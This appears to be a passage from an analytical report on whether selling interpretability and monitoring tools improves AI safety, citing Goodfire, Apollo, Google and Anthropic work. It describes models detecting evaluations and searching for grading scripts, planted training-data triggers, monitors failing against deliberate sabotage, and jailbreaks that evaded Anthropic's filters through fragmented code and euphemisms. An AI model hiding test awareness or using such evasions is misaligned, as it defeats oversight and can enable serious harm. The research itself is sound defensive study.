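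Cheaper access for safety researchers is easier to measure. Goodfire offered everyone half price for Silico's first two months, which would cut the price of a full year from $12,000 to $11,000. An academic who couldn't afford the full price probably couldn't afford that either, so the grants matter more. Balsam said the grants would go mainly to researchers in AI safety and the life sciences, for "at least some period of time", but that the company was still working out the details. Goodfire hasn't said how many safety researchers have received one. A year of free access for a hundred researchers would be worth $1.2 million at list price, about the size of one engagement with a large customer.

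Goodfire's controls on misuse have become stricter as its tools have grown more powerful. When it launched Ember, Goodfire removed features linked to dangerous or explicit material, filtered the system's inputs and outputs, and asked safety researchers to apply for access to the removed features. It also promised regular safety audits but didn't name an auditor or a date.

With Silico, Goodfire also has to worry about an agent that can command large computers. Balsam said Goodfire offered no open-weight models through the platform at launch and required anyone who wanted to use it for hacking research to speak to the company first. He would let a researcher remove the refusals from a small model with 8 billion weights, because he thinks this would harm nobody, but he would not allow the same change to a model with trillions of weights that can act by itself. These distinctions are reasonable,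 and they place a burden on Goodfire that a company with no interest in safety might avoid. However, they only restrain dangerous customers and don't limit how much of its own effort the company puts into performance.

### Customers who pay for assurance

Some buyers want evidence that a system is under control, even if the system works no better afterwards. Goodfire was one such buyer when it obtained a SOC 2 Type II certification, which it announced in May 2026. For this certification, an outside auditor examines how well a company has protected its customers' data over a period of months. Goodfire had good reason to pay for it, even though it does nothing to improve Silico's answers, because business customers often ask for such a report before they sign a contract.

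A similar demand for AI audits would weaken the claim that customers pay only for performance. Legislation could create that demand. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, but a start-up that expects its first legally required audits then still has to pay its staff in 2026 and 2027, and may have to sell something else to do so. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which would create little demand by itself because it doesn't oblige anyone to hire them.

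Audits would bring a different problem, because the company under examination usually chooses and pays the auditor. There are so few frontier developers that one of them could easily provide a third of an auditor's income, which the auditor would risk losing if it reported that a model is unsafe. The conflict gets worse if the auditor also sells the developer RL environments or help with training. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States barred accountants from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would prevent the first kind of drift that Hobbhahn describes, at least for firms that want audit work.

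Some AI developers also pledged in 2026 to host outside evaluators. These pledges could give evaluators much better access to models in training, but they don't necessarily bring in revenue. If donors pay for the work, the pledges strengthen non-profit evaluators and do little for commercial ones. Evaluators paid by the developers have the same conflict of interest as auditors. The pledges are voluntary, so a developer can withdraw when a rival gets ahead, which is when an evaluator's objections would hurt it most.

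Insurance could create demand for monitoring even if no law requires it. Suppose a company runs AI agents with a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. If a monitor halves the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by about $50,000, and the company gains by buying the monitor for $30,000 even if its agents work no faster. Because the insurer pays for losses, it has a reason to check whether the monitor works. The AI Underwriting Company already works in this field.

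The premium reflects only the losses the insurer would have to pay. Policies have limits, and if this one stopped at $10 million, preventing a $10 billion disaster would save the insurer no more than preventing a $10 million one. Insurers also need past claims to estimate a risk. They can get these for deleted databases and leaked records, but not for an AI system that escapes control. Insurance is therefore most likely to pay for protection against frequent, moderate failures. A tool that catches only rare, catastrophic failures would still need a law requiring its use, or funding from a government or donor.

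## Whether commercial use has improved safety tools

One good example would greatly strengthen the defenders' claim that selling safety tools makes them better. It would have to show that customers' use made a tool more accurate, cheaper or harder to fool, and that the improved tool helped with a failure that matters in dangerous systems, such as deception or sabotage. A monitor that only got better at catching leaked phone numbers would not be enough.

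### A filter for personal data

Goodfire's project with Rakuten is its clearest case of a customer's need leading to a working tool. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, Rakuten wanted to keep its customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and emails from reaching the companies that provide its AI models.

The filter runs a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one. A sparse autoencoder turns the small model's internal activity into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses them to decide whether each word fragment is part of someone's personal data. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train the classifier on invented messages. Rakuten's real messages varied much more in format and length, so a filter that did well on the invented ones could easily have failed in use.

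Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that the classifier, which used autoencoder features, performed better on real messages than probes that read the model's raw activations. This surprised the researchers because earlier studies, including one on detecting strategic deception, had mostly found the opposite. They suspect the result is partly due to the large difference between synthetic and real messages, and to the many messages in Japanese, which Llama handles less well. The autoencoder gave no advantage on English text alone. In a podcast interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell discussed why autoencoder features sometimes do worse than raw activations, even at finding personal data. The Rakuten result may therefore not hold for other customers.

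The filter scored 96% on a measure that combines missed items and false alarms, compared with 51% when the researchers simply asked the same small model to find the personal data. Asking a larger model cost about 10 times as much as the filter with GPT-5 Mini and 500 times as much with Claude Opus 4.1.

But Goodfire also tried a conventional alternative, a smaller language model called DeBERTa that it had trained for this one task. DeBERTa matched the filter at finding the exact boundaries of each item and did better on a looser measure. Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend, because a customer who already runs the small model the probes rely on can add a probe for something new at almost no cost, whereas DeBERTa would need more training.

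That flexibility could be useful for safety, but the filter might miss deception. Its probes read the activity of the small model, which receives only the text. If the main model is hiding something, the evidence might be in the main model's own activity, which the probes don't read. Goodfire reports no test of the filter on deception or sabotage.

Rakuten's messages were too sensitive for Goodfire to train on, so the project also shows a limit to the improvement that defenders expect from customers' data. Goodfire still learned which kind of probe worked best on real messages. Outsiders can read about the method, although Rakuten's system is custom-built.

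### Reading very large models

A probe that works on a model with 8 billion weights does little for safety if the dangerous model has a trillion weights and nobody can record its internal activity. Goodfire's February 2026 post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activity from a model of that larger size.

Storage alone makes this difficult. If one layer of a model produces 7,000 numbers for each word fragment, and each number takes two bytes, recording a billion fragments requires 14 terabytes. A company that wants to sell work on its customers' largest models has to solve this problem, so Goodfire plausibly built the infrastructure because of commercial demand. Anthropic had other reasons to build something similar, since it studies its own models.

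The value of infrastructure for safety depends on what researchers use it to detect. Goodfire's safeguards against using Kimi K3 for hacking are encouraging because the model is very large. But it is easier to test whether safeguards prevent misuse than whether a model is deceiving anyone.

When Goodfire studied the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, it released its sparse autoencoders along with databases of the text that most strongly activated each feature. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* explains that R1 is too large for most independent researchers to run. They can use the databases to see what a feature seems to represent, but not to test what changing it does.

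### Catching a model that knows it is being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk published by FAR AI, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described models that searched for the grading script during tests and reasoned about what the grader wanted. The rate of test awareness was 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. When researchers removed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased.

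Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. In June 2026, Goodfire's Santiago Aranguri proposed measuring how close the model comes to mentioning it. His method pauses the reasoning after each sentence and calculates the probability that the model would continue with "The user might be testing". This is the product of the probabilities of the individual words:

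*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

If the five probabilities are, for example, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole sentence is 0.02. A tester would have to run the model about 50 times on average to see it write the sentence once.

Aranguri tried this on two open models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3 32B, in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*. With one response from Kimi per prompt, the method ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary chat 79% of the time. Having another model read 100 responses per prompt for signs of suspicion did so 75% of the time. The method scored 74% before Kimi had written anything, and 83% with a different sentence, "This is clearly a test".

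These test prompts come from Fortress, a set of questions about national security and public safety, so the 79% could partly reflect the difference between dangerous and harmless subjects. Another result avoids this problem by comparing Fortress prompts only with one another. Before Kimi began reasoning, the method predicted which prompts would ever lead it to voice suspicion, scoring 77% on the same scale. Researchers outside Goodfire had already detected evaluation awareness from internal activity. Nguyen's *Probing and steering evaluation awareness* reported a score of about 82% for a simple probe, but on different data, so the scores don't show which method is better.

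This is the Goodfire work most directly useful to people who test dangerous models. It lets them score a prompt before running the test and rewrite it until it looks more natural. The method needs no training, so anyone with access to a model's word probabilities can use it. But Aranguri doesn't name a customer who asked for it, and a university or charity could have done the same work.

The method also hasn't been shown to work in the hardest case, which is a model that behaves differently under evaluation but never expresses suspicion. When one reader asked about this, Aranguri acknowledged that the method depends on the model giving sentences that express suspicion a higher probability, and suggested that probes could catch awareness the model has no tendency to express.

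### Finding faults in training data

A week later, Goodfire published results from predictive data debugging, its method for checking data before training. The researchers studied Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, uses Dolci to train its Olmo models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred kind of response more likely.

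Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, run the responses through a sparse autoencoder and group together examples about similar things. For each group and each concept, they calculate

Δ = (average of *u* inside the group) − (average of *u* outside it)

where *u* measures how much more the concept appears in the preferred response than in the rejected one. Suppose that, for dangerous requests presented as fiction, 10% of preferred responses and 40% of rejected ones contain a refusal. The average of *u* is then −0.3. If it is zero in the rest of the data, Δ is also −0.3, which suggests that training will make the model refuse these requests less often.

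Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* found that DPO on the Dolci dataset improved general performance but made models more likely to answer harmful requests. In some of the pairs responsible, the preferred response went along with a fictional story used to excuse the request. The paper reports that training on the corrected data gave a similar performance gain without the loss of safety.

Goodfire advertises that its predictions match what models learn with an R² of 0.9, meaning they account for about 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed. That figure comes from a version of the method that starts with concepts in the responses. A version that starts with types of prompt reached only 0.58. This second version produced the strangest discoveries, including flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions, invented web links on sensitive subjects, and stories in which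 characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish. These groups often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, so their effects are understandably harder to predict.

Finding a fault doesn't always lead to a fix. Goodfire could only partly reduce the invented links and couldn't fully remove the physics flattery. Both problems would annoy a chatbot's customers, but the lost refusals matter more for safety because a model that fails to refuse could help someone cause serious harm.

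Bhalla and colleagues also tested the approach on faults they had planted. They rewrote the data for 5% of prompts so that the model learned to mention goblins, which it then did in about half its answers on a set of standard tests. Four different corrections greatly reduced this. However, the researchers knew what they had planted and built the detector for it from separate examples. A saboteur would probably choose something less conspicuous, such as a flaw the model adds to code only when a particular company's name appears. A tool that finds unexpected patterns in training data could help an auditor look for such a flaw, but it would be much harder to find than the goblins.

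Any company that trains models could use this tool, and Goodfire offered early access to it through Silico. But its development owed more to Ai2, a non-profit, than to any customer Goodfire has named. Ai2 (2026) explains that Goodfire needed the individual response pairs, checkpoints from different stages of training, the training recipes and a standard set of tests, all of which Ai2 publishes. Goodfire's Leon Bergen said this meant the researchers "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed to a particular effect".

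Bhalla and colleagues appear to cite a customer's privacy filter, the Rakuten project, along with several other studies, as evidence that autoencoder features make good classifiers. If so, a lesson from that filter contributed slightly to a tool that later found a real safety fault. Defenders of commercial use hope for this kind of transfer, but the researchers had enough other evidence to have tried the idea anyway.

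### Monitoring coding agents

Apollo Research's monitor should be a better test of the defenders' claim, because Apollo wants to prevent deception and sabotage. In *The case for AGI safety products* (January 2026), Hobbhahn admitted that his case for monitoring "has not yet been verified in practice."

He expects that a company with a well-calibrated monitor could easily adapt it to new kinds of failure. But a company can only check a monitor's calibration on failures it has seen. If customers' records contain 1,000 accidental deletions and no sabotage, the monitor's ratings may be accurate for accidents but badly wrong for an agent that deliberately chooses actions the monitor rates as harmless.

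Apollo could test whether commercial use has improved its monitor. It could plant sabotage in realistic coding tasks, have an agent try to hide it, and measure how much the monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as one in 1,000 ordinary actions. It could then repeat the test with a version of the monitor from a year later. The difference would reflect both what Apollo had learned from customers and ordinary research progress. To separate the two, Apollo could remove the improvements that came from customers' cases and run the test again.

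Apollo later turned its idea into a product, Watcher, but the launch does not show that Watcher catches deliberate sabotage. Apollo is unusually well placed to test this because it has already studied covert behaviour with OpenAI. Outside researchers could help if Apollo gave them access to Watcher and let them publish the attacks that Watcher missed.

### What the large developers did themselves

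The best evidence that real use improves safety tools comes from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which built the tools for their own products. In January 2026, each published a paper on probes for detecting users who want help with attacks or weapons. A probe adds little computation because it reads activity the model already produces while it answers, so a developer can check every request.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with hacking using probes, which read a model's internal activity, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Existing probes worked on short messages but failed when someone hid a request in a huge amount of code. Training on such long prompts would have raised the training cost 22-fold. The researchers instead designed a probe that takes a weighted average of its readings over each run of ten word fragments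 and uses the highest average, so harmless code elsewhere in the prompt doesn't dilute the signal from a dangerous sentence.

| Classifier | Misses attacks in very long prompts | Misses attacks disguised as stories | False alarms on ordinary short requests | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attention probe | 88% | 43% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| New probe | 3% | 42% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6% | 21% | 0.3% | 2.04% |
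| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 13% | 34% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues call their best probes comparable to the two larger classifiers, although the new probe does slightly worse than both in these results. Its main advantage is its cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower. The researchers got a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, by using the probe for clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to Flash. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

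These findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and the new probe still misses 42% of disguised attacks.

Anthropic's earlier filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Testers also found ways around them, such as scattering a dangerous question across several functions in a computer program and asking the model to reassemble it. Another way was to have the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so that its answer looked harmless to a filter that checked the answer without the question.

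In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a system that examines questions and answers together. A probe inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a separate model, and the system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged one request in 2,000 for refusal. It used about one-fortieth of the computing needed to run a single large filter on every exchange.

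How much refusals have fallen depends on the baseline. The new rate is less than one-seventh of the 0.38% that Anthropic originally reported. But in the paper's comparison of systems, the older design's rate was only 0.073%, and the new rate is about a third lower than that.

The new system also seems harder to defeat. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, testers found one serious weakness and no trick that worked on all eight target questions. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in that many attempts. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because testers would still have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none if the new system were no better.

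Commercial use clearly influenced both projects. Google trained its probes partly on traffic from one of its services and tested them on traffic from another. Anthropic needed a filter that used little enough compute to run on everything and wouldn't drive away customers with needless refusals. This supports the defenders' general claim that practical use improves safety tools. It supports the case for independent safety companies much less, because Google and Anthropic already had the customers, traffic and researchers.

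Goodfire can't easily claim that its commercial work led the developers to use probes. Kramár and colleagues trace simple probes back to research published in 2016, and both they and Goodfire tried a newer design from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. An independent company may still matter to a customer like Rakuten, which wanted a filter for models that other companies provide.

Neither developer's paper shows that these tools would catch a model that was trying to deceive its developer, which might disguise its internal activity. Their probes are meant to detect dangerous requests and answers, which a model has no obvious reason to disguise in that activity.

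### What outside researchers gained

Goodfire's clearest contribution to outside researchers was openly releasing the sparse autoencoders that powered its Ember platform. The January 2025 release covered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B (Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Safety researchers can still study and modify these autoencoders without the company's permission.

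Access to Ember itself was less durable. In February 2026, about 14 months after Ember's launch, Goodfire added a notice to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* saying that the company's autoencoder demo and programming interface (API) "have been deprecated", meaning retired. A researcher whose experiment relied on the service would have had to move it to other software.

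The open autoencoders make such a move possible but don't replace the whole service, because with Ember, Goodfire also ran the models on its own computers. Researchers who want to run Llama 3.3 70B on their own need about 140 gigabytes of memory just to hold the weights at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary computer has. Silico offered a newer option for researchers who could pay for it or get a grant.

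Inspect and Docent, the non-commercial tools for running evaluations and studying agents, serve different purposes from Ember. Inspect's code is open, so a research group can keep using its own copy even if the UK's AI Security Institute stops maintaining Inspect.

Someone still has to pay for computing, and a company may provide a more convenient service than a charity can afford. But any estimate of how much Goodfire's tools added for outside researchers should exclude what those researchers could already do with free tools. Goodfire also relies on free resources. It used Petri, an open testing tool from Anthropic, and WildChat, a public collection of conversations, for its work on test awareness, and its data debugging depended on Ai2.

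Goodfire published a free tool for exploring the faults it had found in the Dolci training data. Anyone training a model on Dolci can look up the examples that weaken refusals and remove them without becoming a Goodfire customer.
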